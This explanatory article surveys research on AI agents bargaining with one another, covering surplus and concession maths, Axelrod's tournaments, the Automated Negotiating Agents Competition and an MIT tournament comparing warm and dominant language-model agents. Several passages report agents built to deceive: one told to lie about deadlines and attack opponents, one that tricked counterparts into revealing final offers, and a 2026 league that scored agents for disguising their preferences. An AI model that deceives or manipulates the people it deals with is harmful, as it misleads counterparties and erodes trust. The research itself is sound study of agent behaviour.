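# Competitions and simulated markets in which AI agents bargain with one another

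## What a negotiation between AI agents involves, and how it is tested

In a negotiation between AI agents, AI systems on both sides exchange offers and make deals for people or firms, called their principals, without a human approving each message. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that such agents could take over much of the work that makes markets costly to use, such as learning prices, haggling and writing contracts. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have also had agents bargain with one another in tournaments and small simulated markets, where the experimenter sets the stakes and can read every message. The vocabulary of these experiments comes mostly from research on human negotiation.

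### Bargaining over a price

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a used desk and a buyer will pay up to $100. Each figure is that party's reservation value, the worst terms the party would accept rather than walk away. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. The total gain from a deal, called the surplus, is $100 − $60 = $40. At $75, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25.

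If the seller's reservation value is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The two gains add up to the surplus, *b* − *s*, whatever the price, so haggling over the price can only move money from one side to the other. Negotiation researchers call a single-issue case like this "distributive" and use "value claiming" to mean taking a larger share of the surplus.

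The parties can still lose the whole $40. Neither knows the other's reservation value, so each has a reason to hold out for more. A concession is a move from one's last offer towards terms better for the other side. If neither side concedes far enough, the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse, and both gain nothing. A seller who insists on $95 gains $35 whenever a buyer agrees, but if only 40 per cent of buyers do, the average gain is $14, slightly less than the $15 from settling at $75 every time. A researcher who averages only completed deals will therefore rate the stubborn seller more than twice as successful as the flexible one, but will rate the flexible seller slightly higher if each impasse counts as zero.

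A reservation value usually reflects the party's next-best option. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which the seller of a used chair could sell it to a furniture store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar chair at a store for $120. The surplus was therefore $80. The researchers scored each agent against its outside option because a walk-away point is partly a matter of judgement, and agents can get it wrong. In one published exchange, a buyer agreed to pay $126 for the chair and a small cushion, although a similar chair cost $120 at the store.

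### Bargaining over several issues

The total gain can change when the parties have several issues to settle and care about them to different degrees. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have agreed on the rent but not on the move-in date or the length of the lease. The tenant wants to move in on 1 June and sign for one year, while the landlord wants 1 July and three years. Getting the preferred date is worth $600 to the tenant and $200 to the landlord. Getting the preferred length is worth $200 to the tenant and $600 to the landlord. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half of what its preferred outcome on that issue is worth to it.

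| Settlement | Tenant's gain | Landlord's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both: mid-June, two years | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| Tenant's date, landlord's length | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Landlord's date, tenant's length | $200 | $200 | $400 |

Meeting halfway on every issue wastes $400, even though it looks fair. Both sides do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. Raising the total in this way is called value creation, and cases that allow it are called integrative.

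To find the trade, at least one party has to learn what the other cares about. But a tenant who admits that the date matters most gives the landlord a reason to ask for something extra in return. Openness can therefore raise the total value of a deal while lowering the open party's share. In the integrative cases of the MIT competition, each side earned up to 3,500 points for the terms it obtained, and an agent that reached no agreement received 500, so an agent that understood its instructions should have refused any package worth less than that to it. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured counterpart satisfaction, or how well the other side rated the negotiation afterwards, which researchers call subjective value. In a single encounter, a poor rating has no effect on an agent's results unless the experimenter makes it part of the score, as they did.

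### How experimenters build an agent

An experimenter can turn a language model into a negotiator largely by writing instructions for it. The MIT team gave the model instructions with four parts before the first message. The first was a standard preface telling the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation. Next came the agent's role, such as buyer or landlord, and the facts of the case, including the agent's own outside option. The last part was a human entrant's written advice on how to bargain.

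Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, at a setting that kept random variation low, so the team could attribute differences in results mostly to the entrants' instructions. In pilot tests, the preface telling agents to forget their training made them follow those instructions more closely, although it does not remove what the model learned.

The agents then take turns. In contests between conventionally programmed negotiators, the rules usually specify the permitted moves. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe the standard procedure, in which one side makes an opening offer, the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away, and the two alternate until the negotiation ends. Language-model agents follow roughly the same pattern but write in ordinary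 prose, so they can also ask questions, flatter, threaten and lie.

Two of the published chair negotiations ended very differently. In the first, a seller told to be nice in all circumstances opened at $100, dropped to $90 and then $85, and accepted $80. Each side gained $40 relative to the store prices. In the second, a seller told to use ruthless tactics opened at $150 and would not go below $140. The buyer offered $120, which would have given the seller the entire $80 gain, but the seller called the offer laughable. The buyer left for the store, and both scored zero.

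Free text also makes it harder to tell when the agents have reached a deal. In another transcript, a seller agent accepted $100, then asked for $110 in its next message. This cannot happen with a programmed negotiator, because acceptance is a separate move that ends the negotiation.

In these experiments, the experimenter writes the outside option or the points into the case, so the agent doesn't have to find out what its principal wants, as it would for a real person. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent has to know this before it can bargain well. People often cannot state their preferences fully, and the agent may misread what they do state. The problem is mild for someone selling a house, who mainly has to weigh price against speed, and much worse for someone buying one.

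### Round-robin tournaments

In a round-robin, every agent meets every other agent. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the best-known example, a tournament between computer programs, most of them written by experts in game theory. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

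Axelrod's 14 entrants, plus a program that moved at random, each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit for Tat, a very short program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, scored the most points. It won again in a second tournament with 63 programs, whose designers knew the earlier results but not how long the matches would last.

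The top eight programs in the first tournament were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. The programs exchanged no messages, so the term described only their choices to cooperate or defect. A nice program could still retaliate, as Tit for Tat did by answering every defection with a defection in the next round.

Later researchers found that Tit for Tat's victory depended a good deal on the tournament's set-up. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to rank the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat came last, because a program that only copies its opponent cannot outscore it. They then divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for Tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and another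 nice program won 30 per cent.

The result of the second tournament has held up better, within limits. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the replays, but it lost its lead when the researchers added a 1 per cent chance that a move would flip by accident. In a larger field of 272 programs, those trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best 1980s entry came sixteenth. The original field had suited Tit for Tat because its programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time.

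Contests between programmed negotiators followed in 2010 with the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which agents make offers rather than choose between cooperating and defecting. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) reports that it grew from 7 teams to 24 by 2015. Entrants had to bargain over several issues without knowing the opponent's preferences. The organisers gave separate prizes for the agent's own result and for the joint result, which correspond roughly to value claiming and value creation. After six years they concluded that no strategy was best in every scenario and that being "too nice" did not help, since uncooperative opponents exploited nice agents. By "too nice" they appear to mean generous towards opponents who give nothing back. Tit for Tat was not generous in that way either, so their conclusion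 may not contradict Axelrod's finding.

The MIT competition applied the format to language-model agents. In its final round, 197 agents met every other agent once in each role, which makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per case. Because every agent faced all the others, none could do well by drawing easy opponents. However, each agent's average depends on which other agents entered, so a different set of entrants could produce a different winner. The tournament alone also cannot establish that a trait such as politeness caused an agent to score well, because entrants write whole sets of instructions and a polite agent may also be better prepared or quicker to settle.

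### Cross-play between models

A test can also keep the case and the instructions the same and change the model. In cross-play, different models bargain with each other. When a model instead bargains with a copy of itself, its average share across the buyer and seller roles is always half the surplus from the deals, so the test cannot show whether the model would gain or lose against a different one. It can still show how often the model reaches agreement, how much value it creates and whether buyers do better than sellers.

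*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and a set of Bayesian agents (programs that revise their estimates as evidence comes in) in the same multi-player bargaining games. The Bayesian agents obtained the highest surplus, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. People and language models obtained about the same total surplus within their own groups, but they used different trading strategies, and the models were more conservative. These equal totals do not show which would gain more if a person bargained with a model.

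Researchers can also use cases for which human results already exist. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) took its cases from a negotiation course for business students, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken such training. No design of this type can fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions, since wording that suits one model may hamper another. The results also become outdated quickly, because developers replace their models within months.

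### Markets with many buyers and sellers

A tournament's organiser decides which agents negotiate with each other, but agents in a market must also find a partner, and other agents' offers change the deal each can expect. In the earlier example of the desk, the seller has a reservation value of $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. If a second buyer appears who would pay up to $90, the seller no longer has any reason to accept $75 from the first.

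Who trades with whom also affects the total gain. Suppose two sellers have reservation values of $60 and $80, and two buyers would pay up to $100 and $70. If the $60 seller trades with the $100 buyer, the gain is $40 and the other two don't trade. If instead the $60 seller trades with the $70 buyer and the $80 seller with the $100 buyer, everyone gets a deal, but the gains are only $10 and $20. Economists call the total gain of all participants welfare, and here it falls from $40 to $30 even though the number of deals doubles. A test with one buyer and one seller cannot detect this loss.

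Aydoğan and colleagues describe a league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in which each programmed agent manages a factory, negotiates with several suppliers or customers at once over price and quantity, and is penalized if it fails to deliver. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is comparable but uses language-model agents that act for customers and businesses.

Markets are the closest of these experiments to commercial use and the hardest to interpret. An agent may do poorly because it bargained badly, never found the best partner, or lost that partner to a rival. The rules of the marketplace, such as the order in which offers arrive, can affect the results as much as the agents' behavior. Each trade also changes the remaining agents' options, so a thousand trades in one simulated market are not a thousand independent observations. To measure the effect of changing the agents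 or the rules, the experimenter has to run the whole market many times.

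## A tournament of agents written by hundreds of people

For the MIT competition, 278 people wrote 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues held it online in February 2025, released a first paper the following month and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The first paper gives smaller counts, 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The main finding was that agents with friendly instructions did better on average than agents with cold ones. The friendly agents tended to get slightly worse terms in their deals, but they made more of them.

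### Entrants, rounds and cases

The organisers recruited through social media, academic mailing lists and negotiation courses, and accepted everyone who applied. About a quarter of the entrants came from the United States. Thirty-seven per cent of the finalists reported considerable or extensive experience of negotiating. The prizes were public recognition, an online negotiation course, and free admission to a summit on AI negotiation that the Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, held in March 2025.

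Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, setting agents against each other and reading the messages as they appeared. They then submitted an agent for a case they had not seen, the sale of a used table. After learning how their agents had done relative to the others, they had five days to revise them and could also practise on a landlord-tenant case. The final consisted of the chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent had to use the same instructions for every role in every case.

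| Case | Agents | Negotiations | Average deal rate | Lowest and highest deal rate of any agent | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (practice round) | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 9% and 96% | 7 |
| Chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 40% and 86% | 10 |
| Employment contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 44% and 84% | 13 |
| Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 39% and 87% | 20 |

The store prices in the chair case left $80 to share, but in nearly a third of the negotiations neither side got any of it. Agents' average results also varied widely, from $9.80 to $49.13 per negotiation in the chair case and from 1,378 to 2,460 points in the rental case. Each agent played 392 negotiations per case in the final, and the rankings settled after about 200, so luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

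### What the scoring rewarded

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on value claiming, value creation, counterpart satisfaction and efficiency, meaning the number of messages an agent needed to reach a deal.

Two of these four qualities depended almost entirely on whether the agents agreed at all. In the employment case, the two sides together earned about 4,290 points when they reached a deal, with a standard deviation of 87, and 1,000 points (500 each) when they didn't. Completed rental deals were nearly as uniform, at about 5,470 points with a standard deviation of 264. Agents that reached a deal therefore created about the same total value whoever they were, but the way they divided it varied.

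Counterpart satisfaction also depended mainly on whether the agents reached a deal. After each negotiation, the other agent used a standard questionnaire to rate the fairness of the process, the relationship and its own satisfaction with the outcome. In completed chair deals, the ratings averaged about 5.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Including impasses raised the standard deviation to 1.14. An agent that avoided impasses therefore raised its scores for value claiming, value creation and satisfaction.

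Since AI agents supplied these ratings, the researchers checked whether people would have given similar ones. They took transcripts from an earlier study in which people negotiated with other people or with AI and then filled in the questionnaire. An AI with no bargaining instructions read each transcript, took the person's role and answered the same questions without seeing the person's answers. Across 228 cases, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.576, which means that the AI's ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's. The researchers conclude that the ratings in the competition probably reflect how people would feel. But people and AI may simply agree that an impasse is worse than a deal, so the correlation doesn't establish whether an AI can tell a pleasant deal from an unpleasant one.

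### The results for warmth and dominance

To compare bargaining styles, the researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, read each entrant's instructions once and score them from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant acting in a friendly, sympathetic or sociable way and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant acting assertively, firmly or forcefully and pressing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. One researcher also rated a random fifth of the instructions by hand. These ratings agreed well with the model's, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

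For each outcome, the researchers then fitted a regression of the form

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ is the average difference in results between agents that are one point apart in warmth and equal in dominance, and β₂ is the equivalent for dominance. For the yes-or-no outcome of reaching a deal, the researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a deal change with warmth and dominance. Each agent appears in hundreds of negotiations, and its results resemble one another, so the researchers widened the margins of error.

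They ran the regressions on all negotiations and again on completed deals only. The table below multiplies their estimates by 50 to show the estimated difference between, for example, an agent that scored 75 and one that scored 25. "Unclear" marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Case | 50 points more warmth, all negotiations | 50 points more warmth, completed deals | 50 points more dominance, all negotiations | 50 points more dominance, completed deals |
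|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | unclear | unclear |
| Chair | +$3 | unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | unclear | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | unclear | unclear |

The warmer agents earned more in all four cases when negotiations that ended without a deal were included. Among completed deals alone, they earned less in three cases and about the same in the chair sale.

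The rental case shows how both results can be true. An agent with a warmth score 50 points higher earned about 90 points less per completed deal. Only 63 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, so the worse terms lowered its average by about 56 points per negotiation. Its overall average was still 226 points higher, so additional deals must have added about 280. A completed deal was worth roughly 2,200 points more to an agent than an impasse, so the warmer agent must have closed about 13 more deals per hundred negotiations. The logistic regression gives a similar figure.

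The 226-point advantage is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the agents' rental averages (208), so warmth was associated with a sizeable difference in an agent's final position. But it predicts little about any single negotiation, because warmth and dominance together account for at most about 1 per cent of the variation in individual earnings.

The results for dominance are less consistent. According to the first paper's summary, dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but the individual cases show this clearly only for the chair and the employment contract. In the chair sale, dominance helped agents as much as warmth did, even with impasses included. It made no clear difference in the table sale, although that was also about price alone. In completed contract deals, every 50 points of dominance reduced the total value by less than half of one per cent.

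Whether a warm agent earns more than a cold one depends on how many deals the harder style loses, which can change with the opponents, the case and the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that every negotiation has a surplus of $100. A warm agent that reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and takes 45 per cent of the surplus averages 0.90 × $45 = $40.50. A cold agent that takes 58 per cent but reaches a deal only 65 per cent of the time averages 0.65 × $58 = $37.70. The cold agent would overtake the warm one if it could raise its deal rate to 70 per cent while keeping its 58 per cent share.

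Vaccaro and colleagues also ran the regressions with the opponent's scores added. In all four cases, agents gained more from having a warm opponent than from being warm themselves. In the rental case, 50 more points of warmth in the opponent was associated with a gain of about 325 points, compared with 228 for the same increase in the agent's own warmth. A warm opponent makes a deal more likely and tends to accept worse terms. Much of the benefit of a friendly agent therefore goes to the other party, which matters to a firm deciding how to instruct its own agent.

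Research on people has found a similar pattern. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) cite two findings they call seemingly contradictory. In one study, communicating warmly in price negotiations led to worse economic results. In another, displays of positive emotion made people more likely to close deals and win concessions. The competition suggests a partial explanation, since a negotiator who closes more deals on slightly worse terms will look weak or strong depending on whether a study measures the terms or the number of deals.

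Few entrants seem to have learned this lesson during the competition. The 157 people whom the researchers could follow from the practice round to the final made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing the first results. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure led entrants to put dominance ahead of warmth. Deal rates were also lower in the final, which the researchers attribute to more complex cases. But that does not explain the drop from 75 per cent for the table to 68 per cent for the chair, since both were simple price negotiations. The change in style may have contributed.

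### NegoMate, Therapist 2.0 and The Art of the Deal

An agent called NegoMate won overall, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). It came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. In the first paper, Vaccaro and colleagues report that the winning agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations.

NegoMate's instructions mostly covered preparation. Before bargaining, the agent had to write a nine-part analysis. It had to rank its objectives, work out what each issue was worth, set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, and consider what the other side probably wanted. It then had to summarise its opening stance, main arguments, planned concessions, target, bottom line and creative alternatives. Writing out intermediate steps before answering is called chain-of-thought reasoning. NegoMate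 wrote its analysis in marked passages that its opponent did not see. The instructions also told it never to name a price first.

In a published chair negotiation, NegoMate's plan set a minimum price of $100, although the store would have paid only $40. It sold for $100 and so gained $60 of the $80 surplus. Such a high minimum can cause an impasse when the buyer will not pay that much, but NegoMate's overall results suggest that this did not happen often.

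Most of this is ordinary advice from negotiation textbooks, but an AI agent can follow all of it before each of several hundred negotiations, which few people would do. The researchers do not report results for NegoMate without the planning step, so it is unclear how much the planning contributed to its victory. Many newer models reason privately before they answer, even unprompted, so an agent with NegoMate's instructions might have less of an advantage among them.

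Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions described it as a therapist rather than a negotiator, with building rapport as its main goal. It was to label the other side's emotions, agree with criticism, give compliments and keep asking questions. It was also to bargain hard by opening with an extreme offer, ignoring the other side's first offer, never revealing its own outside option, and using whatever it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was the seller in the $126 chair sale described earlier. MIT Sloan describes it as effective at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

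The Art of the Deal, an agent modelled on Donald Trump's book of the same name, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its author told it to make extreme demands, lie about deadlines, attack the opponent personally and never retreat. Other agents routinely walked away without a deal, which kept its earnings low.

Therapist 2.0 and The Art of the Deal, the ruthless seller described earlier, both opened with extreme demands and were willing to exploit the other side. Among other differences, Therapist 2.0 was friendly and The Art of the Deal was hostile. In the published chair sales, both opened at $150. Therapist 2.0 came down in small steps, but The Art of the Deal would not go below $140 and lost the sale. It might have lost the sale at that price even if it had been polite.

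Agents could also claim a large share without being friendly. Inject+Voss, which tricked its opponents into revealing their final offers, came second in value claimed, though those opponents were among the least satisfied in the competition.

### Did friendliness produce the extra deals?

The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways.

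Willingness to concede is probably the most important of these differences. Instructions to be kind or ruthless often imply how readily the agent should concede. Warm agents also earned less in the deals they completed, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a friendly agent that conceded as little as a ruthless one could lose most of the extra deals that warm agents make.

The transcripts do not settle the matter. An agent with 50 more points of warmth thanked its opponent about 0.15 more times per message and asked about 0.2 more questions. Thanks might keep an opponent talking, while questions might help an agent find terms the other side will accept, even if it asks them coldly. An agent with 50 more points of dominance had conversations about two turns longer, as one would expect of an agent that was slower to concede.

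Scoring the instructions for warmth introduced another difficulty. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to count advice on improving counterpart satisfaction as a sign of warmth, but counterpart satisfaction was also one of the competition's four published criteria. An entrant who read the rules carefully and wrote instructions for each criterion would therefore have received a higher warmth score, and may also have written better instructions in general.

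Deliberately bad agents may also have exaggerated the effect. One entrant submitted an agent called Loser, instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. In a published negotiation, it demanded $200 for the chair and refused to lower the price, and the buyer left. An agent like this lowers the average at the cold end of the scale but is not evidence about the effect of coldness.

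Vaccaro and colleagues address some of these concerns. The round-robin format rules out easier opponents as an explanation. The estimates for warmth and dominance barely changed when they added the opponent's traits, and their main conclusions held when they allowed the two traits to interact. They left out further controls because too many could have made the estimates unstable. These checks address the choice of opponents, but they cannot separate the effect of friendliness from that of everything else in an agent's instructions.

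Vaccaro and Curhan have since proposed an experiment that could come closer. Researchers would set the agents' warmth and dominance themselves, for example at 50 out of 100 each, through instructions, examples or further training. They would then check with questionnaires and human raters that the agents behaved as intended, and pair agents at every combination of the two traits. The paper reports no results. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that moving from 60 to 70 on such a scale may not change behaviour as much as moving from 70 to 80. To find out whether politeness itself leads to deals, researchers would also have to change the agents' tone while keeping their concessions the same.

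The prize ranking gave weight to satisfaction. This cannot have directly inflated the earnings in the regressions, which were based only on dollars and points, but it did influence what people submitted. Entrants who knew that their agents had to make a good impression probably wrote friendlier ones than a company would write to maximise profit. With fewer friendly agents in the field, average earnings would probably have been lower for everyone, but the competition does not show whether the gap between warm and cold agents would have been larger or smaller.

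### Newer models and other settings

The final paper, like the first, reports results only for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers chose partly because it cost about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o per token (the fragment of text AI companies charge by). They note that others could run the same agents on different models, and promised to release the agents' instructions and the code. No one appears to have published a replication on another model. Vaccaro and Curhan say that a personality may come out differently in another model and that findings of this kind need to be replicated across several.

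Newer models reach agreement much more often in some settings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply-chain bargaining from August 2026, reports a deal rate of 98.9 per cent. The study used fixed instructions, so entrants' styles played no part. In the invented example above, if both agents reached a deal 99 per cent of the time and kept their shares, the cold agent would average about $57 and the warm one about $45. When impasses are that rare, an agent can gain few extra deals by being warm.

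Hard bargaining can still prevent agreement. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), several models played buyers against an unyielding seller. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a deal in only 6.64 per cent of cases. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to bargain reached one in 40 per cent and still made a gain on average. Acceptable deals were therefore available in many of the negotiations that GPT-5.4 failed to close. An agent like The Art of the Deal might fail to reach deals with newer opponents too.

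*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests 18 models in tasks where a teammate presses for its own preferred outcome. The leading commercial models ended without a deal in 1 per cent of runs, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 10 per cent. Even among these newer models, those that held firm more often also failed to agree more often, though runs in which a model held firm still ended in a deal 76 per cent of the time.

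Using one model, GPT-4o-mini, for every agent may also have affected the deal rates. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models reached deals more often with models from the same family than with others, but GPT-4o-mini was an exception, so the shared model is less likely to have inflated the competition's deal rates. The exception also suggests that GPT-4o-mini is not typical, so the competition's results may not hold for other models.

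In the closest later tournament, the agent asking for money had little influence on the outcome. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games played by 15 agents. In each game, one agent asked for money and the other held $100 with instructions to keep as much as possible. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in the amount given, while the identity of the agent asking explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent.

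They also changed the requesters' appeal from a group in crisis to one person in need. The requesters then named an individual in 80 per cent of their messages instead of 44 per cent, yet the holders gave away about the same share of the money, 20 per cent against 22. This is some evidence against the idea that wording alone moves an AI opponent, but it is not a direct test of warmth. The game also differs from the MIT cases. A holder who refuses keeps the $100, whereas a seller who drives away the buyer of a chair loses the gain from the sale, so warmth could not help in this game by preventing lost deals.

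The balance of power between the two sides may matter for the same reason. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. In the chair negotiation, both sides could deal with a store instead.

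Each negotiation was also a one-off between agents with no memory of earlier ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say that repeated dealings could strengthen or change the effect of warmth, since agents could build trust or remember how an opponent had treated them. A reputation for friendliness might bring an agent more business, but opponents might learn that it accepts worse terms.

The team has begun testing the agents against people. By the time of the first paper, 259 people had played 1,550 negotiations against them. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 negotiations per agent, or nearly 20,000 for the 197 finalists.

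## How offers move from the opening to the deal

The MIT competition showed which agents reached deals and on what terms, but little about how their offers changed along the way. A conventionally programmed negotiator follows written rules for what to demand first, how fast to concede and when to accept, so researchers can study each one separately. A language model has to make the same three decisions without such rules.

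### Conceding as the deadline approaches

The best-known concession rule depends only on time:

u(t) = 1 − (1 − r)(t/T)^(1/e)

Here u(t) is what the agent demands at time t, as a share of its best outcome; r is its reservation value on the same scale; T is the deadline; and e is its readiness to concede. The agent starts by demanding everything (u = 1) and will settle for r at the deadline. The value of e determines how its demand falls from 1 to r.

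Suppose r is 0.4 and half the time has passed. An agent with e = 0.2 raises 0.5 to the fifth power, which gives 0.031, and demands 1 − 0.6 × 0.031 = 0.98. An agent with e = 2 takes the square root of 0.5, which is 0.707, and demands 1 − 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.58.

| Share of time used | Demand if e = 0.2 | Demand if e = 1 | Demand if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
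| 75% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a seller rates a price of $100 as 1 and its minimum of $60 as 0.4, the slow version asks $98.75 halfway to the deadline and the fast one asks about $72. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits Faratin, Sierra and Jennings with introducing adjustable rules of this kind in 1998, including some that respond to the other side's behaviour.

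A slow conceder does well against an opponent that concedes sooner, but two slow conceders leave any agreement to the last few rounds. A practice run for the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) in May 2026 included a slow conceder and a steady one (e = 1). In ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), the slow one averaged 5,075 points and the steady one 4,839. Each played only 280 negotiations and the scores varied widely, so chance could easily explain the gap. Both scored zero in at least a quarter of their negotiations, most likely because they reached no deal.

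Other rules base concessions on the opponent's offers rather than on elapsed time. MiCRO, which Dave de Jonge analysed in 2022, ranks every possible deal by its own preferences and moves down the list only when the opponent has also made a new offer. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) recount that MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of the competition, even though it has no model of the opponent. They attribute its success to the regular structure of the competition's older cases.

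### Accepting an offer and estimating the other side's limit

A common rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the agent's own next demand. On its last turn, an agent should accept anything better than its reservation value.

When there are several issues, the agent also has to choose among packages that it values equally. In the earlier lease example, the tenant gains $600 either by getting its preferred date and conceding the length, or by getting its preferred length and two-thirds of what it wants on the date. The landlord gains $600 from the first package and only about $67 from the second, so it is much more likely to accept the first. To tell which package the landlord prefers, the tenant needs an opponent model, meaning an estimate of what the other side wants.

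An opponent model can also estimate the other side's limit. A buyer whose offers rise from $70 to $76, $80 and $82 appears to have a limit not far above $82, although it may be shrinking its steps to give that impression. Suppose a seller with a minimum of $60 believes that another buyer has a 90 per cent chance of accepting $80, an 80 per cent chance of accepting $85 and a 60 per cent chance of accepting $90. If a refusal meant no deal, the expected gains would be $18, $20 and $18, so the seller should ask for $85.

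### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2024

The competition's main league sets a new problem every year. In 2024, each agent had its opponent's valuation of every possible deal but not the opponent's reservation value. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that 21 teams entered. Delay carried no penalty, so most agents refused to concede and waited until the last moment. To estimate the opponent's reservation value, entrants fitted curves to its offers, updated probabilities or trained neural networks.

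The winner, Shochan, also adapted its strategy to the case. Where its concessions would benefit the opponent more, it conceded gradually instead of waiting. It ranked first for its own results, averaging 0.405 against the runner-up's 0.404, and for closeness to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The lead in individual results was so small that it is only weak evidence that gradual concession helped.

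In 2025, one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with successive employers over salary and office days, and only the best offer counted. In another, a buyer wanted a set total quantity from several sellers. Accepting an early deal therefore changed the value of later ones, and the number of possible combinations of deals grew exponentially.

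According to Aydoğan and colleagues, two of the 12 finalists tied for first place with a score of 0.399. One, RUFL, built a tree of possible future deals, estimated how likely each was and stopped at a fixed depth to save time. The other, SAC Agent, used the time-dependent approach described above, but a reinforcement-learning model, trained by trial and error, set the pace of concession. It ignored possible future deals, so planning ahead was evidently not essential to winning. Both agents scored above 0.7 as the central agent, which negotiated with several opponents, and below 0.1 as one of those opponents, perhaps because the central agent could still make deals with the others.

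The 2026 task rewarded deception. Each agent had to estimate the opponent's preferences while disguising its own. In the organisers' example, Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends to want the bananas too, she can give them up as an apparent concession and take all the apples and cherries.

The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gave agent A the score

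advantage of A + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The advantage is the agent's gain over no deal, as a share of the largest gain possible. τ(A) measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately A ranked the deals in B's order of preference, and τ(B) measures how accurately B ranked them in A's. If τ(A) is 0.8 and τ(B) is 0.4, A receives two-thirds of the extra point and B receives one-third. An agent could therefore gain as much from hiding its own preferences and working out its opponent's as from the deal itself.

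In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), ChangAgent led the leaderboard before the final with 5,154 points. The organisers' default agent was last of about 40 with 1,245, although it had come second of five in the May practice run, which had different opponents and scenarios. The organisers announced the winners in August.

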